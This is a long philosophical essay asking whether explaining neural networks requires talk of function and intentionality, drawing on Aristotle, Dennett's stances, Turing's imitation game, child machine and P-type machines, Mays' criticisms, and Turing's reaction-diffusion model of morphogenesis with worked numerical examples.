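# Does explaining learning machines require talk of function and intentionality?

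## What would an explanation without function or intentionality leave out?

A learning machine is a machine whose behaviour changes in response to feedback. Most learning machines now in use are artificial neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through a large array of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. Engineers set the weights by training rather than by hand. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs are good enough. People who work with the result then describe it in words from biology and psychology. They say that a unit is *for* detecting edges, that the system *thinks* a photograph shows a panda, or that the program is *trying* to win. Yet physics has no such words, and everything a network does follows from electronics and arithmetic. Does an explanation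 of the machine require these words, or are they only convenient? Philosophers asked much the same question about animals and minds long before anyone built a neural network, and they supplied most of the terms of the debate.

### Causes, purposes and aboutness

Aristotle treated a cause as an answer to the question "why?" and recognised four kinds: material, formal, efficient and final. The last two matter most here. An efficient cause is the source of a change, and a final cause is the purpose for which something exists or happens. When a sculptor makes a bronze statue, the efficient cause is the sculptor's craft. The statue is the final cause of each step, such as making the mould, melting the bronze and pouring it. An explanation of a thing by what it is for or what it brings about is called teleological. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*,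 the explanation of the statue does not depend on anything the sculptor believes or desires. Aristotle could therefore use it as a model for explaining plants and animals, whose growth involves no plans.

Final causes have had a bad reputation in modern science, partly because they seem to let the future act on the past, as when the finished tooth is said to explain the tooth's growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists this among four reasons for distrust given by the biologist Ernst Mayr. The other three are that purposes introduce a special life-force, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attribute minds to things that have none. Most present-day defenders of purpose in biology want an account that avoids all four problems.

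Explanations of organisms usually refer to function, meaning what a part is for. The heart's function is to pump blood. A nose can hold up a pair of glasses, but that is a lucky accident, and a good account of function should exclude it. Many philosophers also want an account to explain something about the organism and to allow for malfunction, so that a heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping. Philosophers have long disputed whether a part's function comes from past selection or from what the part now contributes to the whole.

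Some things clearly get their purposes from outside themselves. In the *Introduction* to a history of teleology, McDonough (2020) describes a box that once held shoes and now holds his son's Legos. Both functions came from the people who used the box. But when the boy goes to his room to play, his purpose does not seem to come from anyone else.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the rain, and a fear of wolves is about wolves. Philosophers call these intentional states, and what such a state represents is its content. The term doesn't refer to acting on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* stresses that an intention, in the everyday sense, is just one intentional state among many. A person can have a belief about dinosaurs without planning to do anything about them. It is less clear whether something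 can have a purpose without having any state that is about something. When McDonough's daughter goes to the kitchen to get a cookie, her action has a goal and also involves a thought about a cookie. A flower may open in the morning to attract pollinators, but nobody supposes that it has thoughts about bees. Some philosophers conclude that purpose doesn't require intentionality, while others suspect that the flower's purpose is a figure of speech.

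### One learning step

The smallest possible network can show what learning looks like when described without function or intentionality. It has a single unit, which multiplies its input by a single weight. The weight is 0.5 and the input is 2, so the output is 1, but the engineer wanted 3.

Training needs a number that measures how bad this is, the loss. A common choice is half the squared error. The error is 1 − 3 = −2, and the loss is therefore ½ × (−2)² = 2. The next thing to find is how the loss would change with a small change in the weight. For this unit the answer is the error times the input, −2 × 2 = −4, and the minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller loss. The training rule moves the weight against this slope, by a fraction known as the learning rate, here 0.1:

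new weight = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9

With the same input, the output is now 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the loss has dropped from 2 to 0.72. A second step raises the output to 2.28, and each further step closes two fifths of the remaining gap to 3. In a large network, the same procedure adjusts billions of weights at once.

This arithmetic contains no reference to a purpose. The 3 is a constant like the others, and nothing in the calculation shows that someone wanted it. If the learning rate is 0.6 instead of 0.1, the first step takes the weight to 2.9 and the output to 5.8, further from 3 than before, and every later step moves the output further away still. An engineer would say that the training has failed, but the rule has not changed and each line of the calculation is still correct.

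The example is a case of supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input. Networks that label photographs usually learn this way, from many photographs that people have already labelled.

In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward, a number that scores what the system did without giving the correct answer. The system's outputs also affect its later inputs. For example, a program that learns chess from its wins and losses faces positions that its own earlier moves helped to produce.

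### Three descriptions of a picture sorter

Suppose engineers train a network on labelled photographs of things like pandas, buses and sofas until it labels most new photographs correctly. We can describe the trained network in at least three ways, which correspond to the three "stances" that Dennett (1971) distinguished in *Intentional Systems* for predicting the moves of a chess computer.

The physical description gives the weights, the voltages in the chip and the brightness of each pixel, and derives the result from the laws of nature. In principle it predicts every label that the sorter will ever produce. In practice it is unworkable for most purposes, and Dennett thought this was true even for the chess computers of 1971. It is useful when something simple has gone wrong, such as when the machine is under water or unplugged. The physical description can predict such a breakdown, but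 it gives no reason to call it a breakdown. A flooded chip obeys the same laws as a dry one, and if the sorter labels a photograph of a panda "sofa", the voltages explain that label as fully as they would have explained "panda". We can call something an error only if we have some idea of what the chip is for or what the photograph shows.

A functional description divides the sorter into parts and gives each a job. In image classifiers the early layers may come to act as edge detectors while later layers respond to parts of objects, as Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe. Suppose that one unit near the output is highly active for pandas and quiet for nearly everything else. "This unit detects pandas", the engineers say, and they can now make predictions without a single voltage. Show the sorter a panda and the unit will become active, and the label will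 follow. Switch the unit off and the sorter should fail on pandas but carry on as before with buses. There is room for error too. If someone corrupts the weights that feed the unit, it may still have the function of detecting pandas and simply be unable to perform it, much as a diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. (On some accounts of function the damaged part just loses its function, so even this much is open to dispute.)

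Dennett called this approach the design stance, and his example was a radio engineer with a wiring diagram that shows each component's task. Nobody drew such a diagram for the picture sorter, because neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that takes trained networks apart to find out how they work, have learned to be careful with claims like "this unit detects pandas". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that single neurons often don't map cleanly onto functional roles. Panda detection may be spread over hundreds of units, or the unit may also do something unrelated. The claim is therefore a hypothesis, and the experiment with the switch is one way to test it.

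In the intentional description, the sorter takes the photograph to show a panda. Dennett predicted the chess computer's moves by assuming that it had certain information and goals, then asking which move would be most reasonable. This worked for chess when no other method was manageable. It helps much less with a picture sorter, which has only one thing to do, so assuming that it takes the photograph to show a panda predicts the label "panda" and very little else. If the sorter were connected to a robot that had to keep away from large animals, the description would be more useful, because the same supposed belief would predict the label, a change of direction and perhaps an alarm.

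Even for the bare sorter, however, the intentional description allows for an error that isn't caused by damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing in the street and sees it as a cat. This is misrepresentation, because the content of the person's state is *cat* but the object is paper, and it can happen when the eyes and brain are working properly. Similarly, the sorter may label a black-and-white dog in the snow "panda" even though every unit has worked exactly as it does with pandas.

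But the sorter has made a mistake only if the state inside it has the content *panda*. If the state instead means "panda or black-and-white dog in snow", it was right about the dog. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren apply it to machine learning. They argue that no record of what makes a unit active can settle what the unit represents, because the record includes the supposed mistakes along with everything else. The engineers can say that the *label* is wrong, since they know what label they wanted. It is much harder to say whether anything inside the sorter is wrong independently of what they wanted.

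### What "requires" can mean

So the physical description leaves out malfunction and misrepresentation. It may still leave out nothing real, since these may be only ways of talking. The claim that an explanation of learning machines "requires" function or intentionality can mean any of three things, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

The practical claim is that people cannot explain learning machines without talking about function and intentionality. The standard example is Dennett's chess-playing computer. He called the decision to treat the computer as a believer "pragmatic", and he pointed out that the prediction is the same whether one speaks of the computer's beliefs or of its information store. The practical claim is hard to deny for large networks, since nobody explains one by listing its weights. But the claim is about human limits, and a reasoner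 with unlimited time and memory could presumably do without such talk.

According to the explanatory claim, even that calculator would miss something. In a passage of Plato that McDonough quotes, Socrates, in prison, mocks anyone who would explain why he is sitting there by his bones and sinews without mentioning that he judged it right to stay. Aristotle made a similar case about teeth. Sharp front teeth and broad molars regularly grow in this useful arrangement, and he argued that coincidence cannot explain such a regular connection between the growth of a part and the needs of the animal. He was answering the suggestion that teeth are useful only by coincidence, just as rain falls because vapour cools and only happens to make the corn grow. His argument is an inference to the best available explanation rather than a proof, and Darwin later offered a rival explanation.

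A version of the argument applies to the panda unit. Suppose engineers train the sorter twice, from different starting weights, and a part that responds to pandas appears both times. A complete list of the weight changes in each run would explain each result separately, but it would not bring out what the runs have in common, which is that weights that helped to pick out pandas lowered the loss. Citing this common factor seems to explain the part by its useful effect. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to a form of artificial selection, but cautions that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the weights in the direction of lower loss. A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that "lowered the loss" is a mathematical fact with no purpose in it. The disagreement is then about whether such an explanation counts as teleological.

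The independence claim is the stronger claim that functions and intentional states exist whether or not anyone describes them. Philosophers who derive content from function usually hold something like this. They want to find the real nature of mental states, as chemists found the real nature of water, which people could already recognise. A person can accept the practical claim and reject this one, as Kant more or less did. He thought people must reason as if nature contained purposes, although they can never establish that it does. Spinoza thought purposes were an illusion. Dennett, in 1971 at least, counted a thing as an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour, so his view falls short of the independence claim.

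Biologists and philosophers who debate purpose in organisms also have trouble keeping these claims apart. *What's at stake in the debate over naturalizing teleology?* (2023) argues that both supporters and critics of natural purposes confuse the question of whether talk of an organism's goals would improve biological explanations with the question of what the existence of such goals would mean for our general conception of nature. Answering the first question may not help answer the second.

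The philosopher Justin Leiber reads Alan Turing as drawing a line between the study of minds and the natural sciences. On this reading, explanations of living bodies were to use only physics and chemistry, and stories about what an organ evolved for belonged with human history, where talk of purposes is appropriate. Yet Turing also proposed to build a simple "child machine" and teach it, and he compared its improvement with evolution. Defenders of function reply that biology itself cannot obey such a rule. Teleological notions are "largely considered ineliminable" from the modern biological sciences because they help to explain things there, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on biology, as revised in February 2026. If the defenders are right about hearts and teeth, the parts of a trained network might have functions for similar reasons, and the content of its states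 might depend on those functions. But if the view Leiber attributes to Turing is right, neither an appeal to evolution nor a likeness between training and evolution makes talk of minds part of natural science.

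## How did Turing separate mind from body, and what was his child machine?

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens by asking whether machines can think. Turing didn't want to answer by looking up how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think", since that would leave the matter to an opinion poll. He asked instead how well a machine could do in what he called the imitation game. The sentence that suggests a separation of mind from body comes from his discussion of this game.

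### The imitation game

At first the game has only human players, a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must work out which is the man. The man tries to bring about the wrong answer, so if asked about his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. Insisting that she is the woman does little good, because the man can write the same thing. They all type, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't identify the players by their voices.

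Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would now be wrong as often as when a man and a woman were playing. Later in the paper he gives the woman's part to a man, so the interrogator has to tell a machine from a man. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with storage for a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

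One of Turing's sample answers contains an arithmetic error. When the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, the player waits about thirty seconds and gives 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. The wrong answer is still a rather good imitation of a person doing arithmetic.

Turing would have liked to admit machines of every kind to his imitation game, including one whose builders cannot explain how it works because they used largely experimental methods. That description fits a trained neural network well. He also wanted to exclude people born in the usual way, but noticed that someone might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, which he would consider a great feat of biology but not the building of a thinking machine. In the end he admitted only digital computers. He thought this a small restriction, since a digital computer with enough storage and speed can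 mimic any machine that moves in distinct steps between a finite number of states.

### A line between capacities, or between sciences?

Turing thought the game had the advantage of drawing "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He wrote that no chemist claims to be able to make a material just like human skin, and that even if one could, there would be little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. Nor should a machine be penalised for failing to shine in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The separate rooms and the typing keep such things from affecting the result. In this passage, Turing separates physical from intellectual capacities to make the test fair. He doesn't mention the natural sciences there, or how anyone should explain either kind of capacity.

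Leiber takes the line to separate the cognitive from the natural sciences. Some of Turing's other remarks do favour a separation. People had made much of the fact that brains and computers both use electricity, but Turing thought this similarity very superficial. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer planned in the nineteenth century but never completed, was to have used wheels and cards, yet Turing considered it in a sense equivalent to the electronic machines of 1950. He advised anyone who wanted a real likeness between brains and computers to look for "mathematical analogies of function". By "function" he meant the operations a thing carries out, not what it is for. A theory of thinking could then describe the operations without describing the material. This would make the theory abstract, but it wouldn't make it a different kind of science. The theory of levers is part of physics,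 even though it applies to steel and wooden levers alike.

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing seems quite willing to let natural science explain the mind. He considered an argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules tells a person what to do in every situation. He agreed that there is no complete set of "rules of conduct", such as stopping at red lights. But he distinguished these from "laws of behaviour", which are laws of nature applied to a man's body, for example that he will squeak if you pinch him. Only observation could show whether such laws cover everything a person does, and failing to find them would not prove that they don't, however long we searched. He also compared studying the mind to peeling an onion. We explain one operation in mechanical terms and strip it off as not belonging to the "real" mind, then do the same with the next. If we eventually reach a skin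 with nothing inside it, he wrote, "the whole mind is mechanical".

Turing's 1948 remark that intelligence is an "emotional concept" supports Leiber's case better. Turing held that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Nobody would say this of mass or temperature. If Turing was right, physics and chemistry could not adopt the word "intelligent", and the independence claim fails for intelligence at least in part. However, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues in *Child machines* that intelligence does not depend solely on the observer, because people may react to a machine as if it were intelligent when it isn't, and that this is why Turing needed a test.

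Stacewicz, Kubiak and Greif (2024) find that Turing worked with different kinds of mechanism in different fields, and that he considered whether some domains might lie beyond any mechanistic account. This is compatible with Leiber's reading, although using several kinds of mechanism does not divide the sciences into two groups. It is also unclear how much theory a remark about test design can support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* notes that Turing never described himself as a philosopher. In his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, Jack Copeland reports that Turing's friend Robin Gandy said Turing wrote it less as a contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda". The paper by itself supports separating intellectual from bodily capacities, and operations from materials. To derive two sciences from it, Leiber has to add Turing's 1952 work on biological form, which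 kept to physics and chemistry.

Leiber's earlier book, from 1991, made a suggestion about the game that does fit the text closely. A test for machines that starts with a man pretending to be a woman is odd, since a man who succeeds doesn't become a woman. On Leiber's account, he succeeds because he has managed to *think* like a woman, and a machine that passed as a human being would likewise have to be able to think like one. Proudfoot and Copeland, in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, accept this as the best explanation of Turing's set-up. They conclude that Turing was not defining thought as a kind of behaviour. Good answers are evidence of the thinking that produced them, though how good that evidence is remains a separate question. The closed door removes irrelevant evidence, as a screen does at an orchestral audition.

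Proudfoot and Copeland also reject Leiber's argument, in the same book, that some Turing machine must match any given mind because such a machine can carry out any formal procedure. A Turing machine, which Turing described in 1936, is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. Leiber's conclusion follows only if a step-by-step procedure could calculate everything the mind does, and Turing himself had proved that some things cannot be calculated by any such procedure. Whether a computer could reproduce what a brain does is therefore an empirical question.

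Turing's treatment of the brain in 1950 is more modest than Leiber's. He admitted that the nervous system does not move in distinct steps, and that a small error about the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next. He replied with the example of the differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value this machine would give for π, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with the middle value the most likely. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. At most, this shows that the difference between brain and computer need not appear in typed answers.

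### Unorganised machines

By 1950 Turing had already tried to teach a machine. In the 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* he described "unorganised machines", which are built largely at random from standard components. One kind was a network of two-state units, a simple model of neurons, with a clock to keep them in step. Turing believed that suitable training could organise a large enough network to do any required job, and he conjectured that an infant's cortex is an unorganised machine. The idea appealed to him partly because a random arrangement doesn't need a very complex system of genes to produce it. Historians usually credit the idea of training an initially random network to the psychologist Donald Hebb, whose book came out in 1949, but Proudfoot and Copeland argue that Turing had it first.

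Turing used a different design, which he called the P-type, for his experiments with reward and punishment. It is a Turing machine with gaps in its table of rules. When the machine reaches a gap, it fills in a random entry, marks the entry as tentative and acts on it. A "pain" signal cancels the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Suppose the table has no entry for what to do when the machine reads a 1. The machine randomly picks "move left", and the teacher sends pain, which cancels the entry. The next time, it randomly picks "move right", the teacher sends pleasure, and from then on it always moves right when it reads a 1. As with the single-unit network in the previous section, nothing in the procedure refers to what the teacher wants.

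Proudfoot reports that Turing found the result of his experiments "disappointing". He had no suitable computer, so he relied on "paper machines", people who followed written rules with pencil, paper and rubber. His method included letting the P-type run while the pain signal stayed on, and the machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. Turing thought he could probably organise a P-type into a universal machine, one able to do the work of any other Turing machine, but not easily unless he gave it a systematic external memory. With that memory, the machine would hardly have been unorganised.

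In the 1948 report, Turing also suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. He briefly described evolution as a search for combinations of genes, with survival value as the criterion, and took its remarkable success as some confirmation of the suggestion. But survival value is a criterion only in the sense that combinations lacking it tend to disappear, and no one has to apply it.

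### The child machine

In 1950 Turing proposed the child machine as a quicker way to get a machine to play the imitation game than writing the whole program by hand. He thought the program would need roughly a billion digits, and he could write about a thousand a day. At that rate, sixty people would need about fifty years of steady work, even if they discarded nothing. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so it might be easier to program a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be slight enough to program easily.

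Nobody could expect to get the child right at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing saw an obvious connection with evolution here, and he set it out in three equations:

- *Structure of the child machine = hereditary material.* The structure is the program as it stands before any lessons, and it corresponds to what an animal inherits.
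- *Changes of the child machine = mutations.* These are the differences between one child machine and the next.
- *Natural selection = judgment of the experimenter.* The experimenter compares how well the machines learn, and keeps the better design.

Turing's equations do not include education. Lessons change the child machine but are not mutations, just as schooling does not change a child's genes. In modern machine learning, the repeated adjustment of a network's weights corresponds mostly to education. The equations apply when engineers train two networks of different design and continue with the one that learned better. Turing's comparison therefore differs somewhat from the one in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which likens training itself to artificial selection.

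He came closer to it near the end of the paper, where he described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He recommended including a random element in the search. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can work systematically through 51, 52 and so on until reaching 81, which works, or one can pick numbers at random. Random picking may waste time on repeats, but it needs no record of past failures and cannot get stuck in a long stretch without solutions. Turing noted that evolution also uses the random method and could not use the systematic one, because nothing can keep track of the gene combinations that have already failed.

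Turing hoped that the experimenter would be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent observer should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would help. For example, if a pupil keeps losing the beginning of long instructions and the experimenter finds that its memory is too small, the next machine can have a larger one. In animals with the same weakness, a better memory would have to arise by chance and then improve survival and reproduction enough to spread. The training rule for the single-unit network differs from both processes, since its changes aren't random but don't require anyone to diagnose a weakness.

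For the lessons themselves, Turing again began with reward and punishment. The machine is built so that events shortly before a punishment signal become unlikely to happen again, and events that led to a reward become more likely. Turing pointed out that these definitions do not presuppose any feelings in the machine. He also saw that such signals carry very little information. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Turing's example was a child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" in this way, with a blow for every "no", and who would end up "very sore indeed". Each yes or no can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so ten of them can pick out one text from 1,024, and a whole poem would take thousands.

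Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in some language. In one possible design, the machine stores sentences and gives each a status, such as conjecture or well-established fact. When the teacher says, "Do your homework now," the machine stores the fact that the teacher said so. It has already stored as fact that everything the teacher says is true, so it classes the order itself as well established. The machine then starts the homework, because its builder has arranged for any order in that class to trigger the matching action.

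Turing held that a learning machine's basic rules stay fixed while more limited ones change, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. This was his reply to the objection that a machine that changes its own rules may seem paradoxical, since its rules were supposed to determine how it would react to anything. He also expected the teacher of a child machine to know little about what was going on inside it, whereas someone who uses a computer for calculation normally wants a clear picture of its state at each moment.

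### Could the child machine grow up?

Wolfe Mays, an early critic, was a philosopher at the University of Manchester, where Turing also worked. Mays (1952), in *Can Machines Think?*, objected to the vocabulary of decisions, homework, punishment and reward. He argued that such words refer to private experience, and that anyone who applies them to a mechanism suffers from "more than a mild attack of animism". He wondered whether punishing the machine meant anything more than switching its power supply on and off, and pictured someone balancing a calculating machine on his knee to chastise it. Mays was wrong to say that Turing had left all these words undefined, because the 1950 paper defines reward and punishment by their effect on what the machine is likely to do next.

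Mays had a better argument about the word "mimic". Turing had written that digital computers can mimic a human computer, meaning a person who calculates by fixed rules. According to Mays, mimicking is imitating on purpose. A pianola, which plays a piano from a roll of punched paper, produces the same music as a pianist but doesn't mimic anyone, and Turing could claim only that the machine's performance is similar to the person's. The same point applies to the imitation game. The man who plays it is trying to mislead the interrogator. When a machine plays, the interrogator's mistake may be merely an effect of its answers, and any intention to mislead may belong to the programmer. Counting the interrogator's mistakes does not show that the machine intended to cause them.

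Mays also disliked the notebook, which reminded him of John Locke's theory that the mind at birth is a blank tablet. He thought that a child's mind might have a good deal more structure than Turing assumed. He added that without a program the machine is nothing like a mind, while with one it is no longer blank, because it contains innate ideas put there by a human programmer instead of a benevolent God. Turing had partly allowed for this, since he wrote of little mechanism, not none, and left open whether to make the child as simple as possible or to build in a complete system of logic. Experiments can show how much structure a learner needs at the start. It is harder to answer Mays on where the initial structure gets its meaning, since in Turing's example someone other than the machine decided which sentences counted as orders.

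Proudfoot's doubts about child machines concern the body. She traces Turing's proposal through to developmental robotics, where engineers try to give robots the social abilities of an infant. Her main example is Kismet, a now retired robot head built by Cynthia Breazeal, with movable features and a babyish voice. Visitors spoke to it in baby talk and apologised for disturbing it. Proudfoot denies that Kismet smiled. A chimpanzee can make much the same shape with its mouth and mean something else by it. She argues that the shape is a smile because of the behaviour around it. A smile comes and goes fluidly among other expressions, people smile at friends rather than enemies, and their further actions show whether the smile is welcoming or cynical. Kismet had too little of this behaviour, whatever its visitors felt. Her argument applies only to Kismet, and she sees no reason why a machine could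 never smile.

If Proudfoot is right, the line Turing drew between mind and body is less sharp than he thought, because a smile is both a movement of the face and an act of communication. Turing was unsure how much a mind needs a body. In 1948 he thought that learning languages depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion" to be feasible for a machine without them. In 1950 he suggested buying the machine the best sense organs available and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He also cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Language models have since learned to produce fluent English from text, without moving around or having anyone point at things for them. Turing's 1948 worry was therefore too strong if it concerned producing language, but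 it is harder to say whether the models' words are about anything.

In *The Feasibility of Turing's Child-Machine*, González Fernández (2025) makes the more sweeping objection that algorithms alone can never turn the child machine into a thinking adult. An algorithm is a procedure that anyone can follow without insight. A person who understood no mathematics could find the largest number that divides both 99 and 15 by following these steps: dividing 99 by 15 leaves 9, dividing 15 by 9 leaves 6, dividing 9 by 6 leaves 3, and dividing 6 by 3 leaves nothing, so the answer is 3. But a machine programmed to look for two odd numbers whose sum is odd will search forever. A thoughtful adult notices that the task is hopeless and stops. González Fernández attributes this to introspection and critical reflection, which he thinks no algorithm can supply.

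González Fernández mainly targets the older kind of artificial intelligence, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand. If his argument worked, it would also apply to trained networks, since they run on algorithms too, but it doesn't seem to work. A program that looks for two odd numbers with an odd sum by checking one pair after another will never detect that the search is hopeless, but a second program could inspect the task, work out that two odd numbers always have an even sum, and end the search. Turing's work does show that no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. González Fernández follows the physicist Roger Penrose in thinking that conscious insight can go further, but nobody has shown that people can settle all such cases either. Proudfoot and Copeland take seriously the possibility that brains do something no algorithm can do, but they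 treat it as a question for research and have little patience with Penrose's attempt to prove it from logic.

Turing also considered introspection. Proudfoot quotes his suggestion that, late in its education, the machine's memory might include important parts of its own earlier states, so that "it would begin to remember what its thoughts had been". González Fernández would presumably reply that a stored record is not a conscious experience. He relies for that on John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for symbols in a language he doesn't know. He concedes in a note that the experiment yields only a reasonable doubt.

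### Is nature like an experimenter?

Turing used selection as a model for what the experimenter does. Leiber reverses the comparison, treating nature as the experimenter. The third equation gives him some excuse, because natural selection is on the left, where the other two equations have the machine. But Turing was explaining how to build something, so he wanted his readers to see redesigning a machine as a kind of evolution and didn't need to persuade them that evolution is a kind of experiment.

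The direction of the comparison matters because an experimenter wants a result and can think ahead, while natural selection does neither. Some animals leave more offspring than others without anyone judging them. Turing expected the experimenter to be faster because of these differences, so his argument would fail if nature had the experimenter's intelligence. A reader who reverses the comparison and concludes that nature has purposes has taken those purposes from the experimenter. Mays gave a similar warning about machines. He pointed out that hardly any machines occur in nature, and that people design the ones we have to perform particular functions. He therefore called machine analogies a variety of animism, and denied that describing a person as a machine makes us any more objective.

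The image also does not prove that nature has no purposes. Suppose the experimenter enlarges the child machine's memory and keeps the new design because it can follow long instructions. We can say that the memory is for following instructions because the experimenter added it for that reason, or because the design survived due to that effect. Both explanations give the same answer here, so the example cannot show which one gives the memory its function. An animal's memory has only a history of selection, and whether that is enough to give it a function is a question about biology.

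The two explanations can differ even for Turing's child machine. An experimenter may make a random change, find that the machine now learns better, and keep the change without discovering why. The altered part then remains because of an effect that nobody intended or has identified. This is about as close as the child machine comes to an organism, but the experimenter still wanted a machine that learned well.

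## Did Turing explain living things without purpose, and is evolution only history?

Turing's work in biology was about growth rather than evolution. In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, Turing (1952) asked how the genes of a fertilised egg could determine the anatomy of the resulting organism. He proposed no new laws for living matter and suggested only that "certain well-known physical laws are sufficient to account for many of the facts". Leiber relies on this paper to claim that biology, as a physical science, has no place for purposes. He concludes that the theory of evolution cannot connect the study of minds with natural science. Turing's explanation of form does not need purposes, but it is much less clear that anything follows about evolution.

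### How a uniform tissue becomes patterned

A very young embryo is a hollow ball of cells that looks the same from every direction, apart from slight irregularities that differ from one embryo to the next. Chemical reactions and diffusion don't favour any direction, so a perfectly symmetrical ball would stay symmetrical and could never turn into a horse. Turing argued that the irregularities matter, even though it makes little difference which ones an embryo has. In a stable system they fade, but in an unstable one they grow until the symmetry is gone. An electrical oscillator starts up in much the same way, from random disturbances in its circuit. The circuit determines the frequency and strength of the oscillation, while the disturbances affect only its timing.

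Turing imagined substances, which he called morphogens (form producers), that react together inside cells and diffuse between them. He left out growth, electrical properties and the internal structure of the cell, and admitted that his model was "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification".

His smallest example has two neighbouring cells and two morphogens, X and Y. In each cell, reactions change the two concentrations at these rates:

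- X changes at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1.
- Y changes at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1.

More X therefore speeds up the production of both substances, and more Y slows it down. A negative rate means the cell destroys the substance faster than it makes it. Each substance also diffuses from the cell that has more of it to the cell that has less. The flow is 0.5 times the difference for X and 4.5 times the difference for Y, so Y flows nine times as fast for the same difference.

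When every concentration is 1, both formulas give zero and there are no differences for diffusion to act on, so nothing changes. Suppose that a chance disturbance then leaves slightly more of both substances in cell 1 and slightly less in cell 2, so that X is 1.06 in cell 1 and 0.94 in cell 2. Reactions in cell 1 now produce X at the rate 5 × 1.06 − 6 × 1.02 + 1 = 0.18. Diffusion carries X away at the rate 0.5 × (1.06 − 0.94) = 0.06, which leaves a gain of 0.12. Similar sums give the other figures:

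| | X in cell 1 | Y in cell 1 | X in cell 2 | Y in cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Change from reactions | +0.18 | +0.22 | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Change from diffusion | −0.06 | −0.18 | +0.06 | +0.18 |
| Total change | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.12 | −0.04 |

The cell with more X and Y gains more of both, while the other cell loses some of both. In cell 1, X is 0.06 above its starting value and growing at the rate 0.12, while Y is 0.02 above its starting value and growing at the rate 0.04. Each excess grows at twice its own size per unit of time, so the difference between the cells grows exponentially, doubling about every 0.35 units.

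This is surprising, because diffusion normally evens things out, as when ink spreads through water. A single cell with these reactions is stable. If it has a little too much X, it makes more Y, and the extra Y brings X back down. When two cells are in contact, however, most of the extra Y leaks into the neighbour before it can bring X down. Cell 1 makes Y at the rate 0.22 and loses it at 0.18, but it makes X at 0.18 and loses it at only 0.06. The Y that escapes then holds down X in cell 2. If both substances spread at the slower rate of 0.5, the difference between the cells would eventually die away.

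Turing chose these numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and he described imaginary reactions that would produce them. He also had to explain how a tissue could be in such an unstable state, since a system tends to leave an unstable state as soon as anything disturbs it. He proposed that a stable state can gradually become unstable, and compared it to a rod hanging from a point just above its centre of gravity. If a mouse climbs the rod, the rod eventually starts to swing. In an embryo, a slow change in temperature, size or the supply of some other chemical could have the same effect.

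The growth cannot continue forever. Turing compared it to a colony of bacteria, which grows exponentially only until its food runs short, and he expected most tissues to settle into a new, stable arrangement. In one of his later examples, which uses more plausible reactions, a ring of six cells can stay at X values of 7.5, 3.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 7.5, with much more X in two neighbouring cells than in the rest. The molecules keep moving and reacting, and the pattern lasts only as long as the tissue receives energy.

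On larger rings, the concentrations form waves with evenly spaced peaks. The chemistry determines a preferred distance between peaks, and dividing the circumference by this distance gives their approximate number. In one of Turing's calculations the result was 3.33, so he expected three peaks most often and four next most often. He thought that waves like these might explain the five to ten tentacles of *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal. A piece cut from a *Hydra* rearranges itself into a complete animal. At one stage it is a plain tube. Later, a stain shows patches around the head end where the tentacles will grow.

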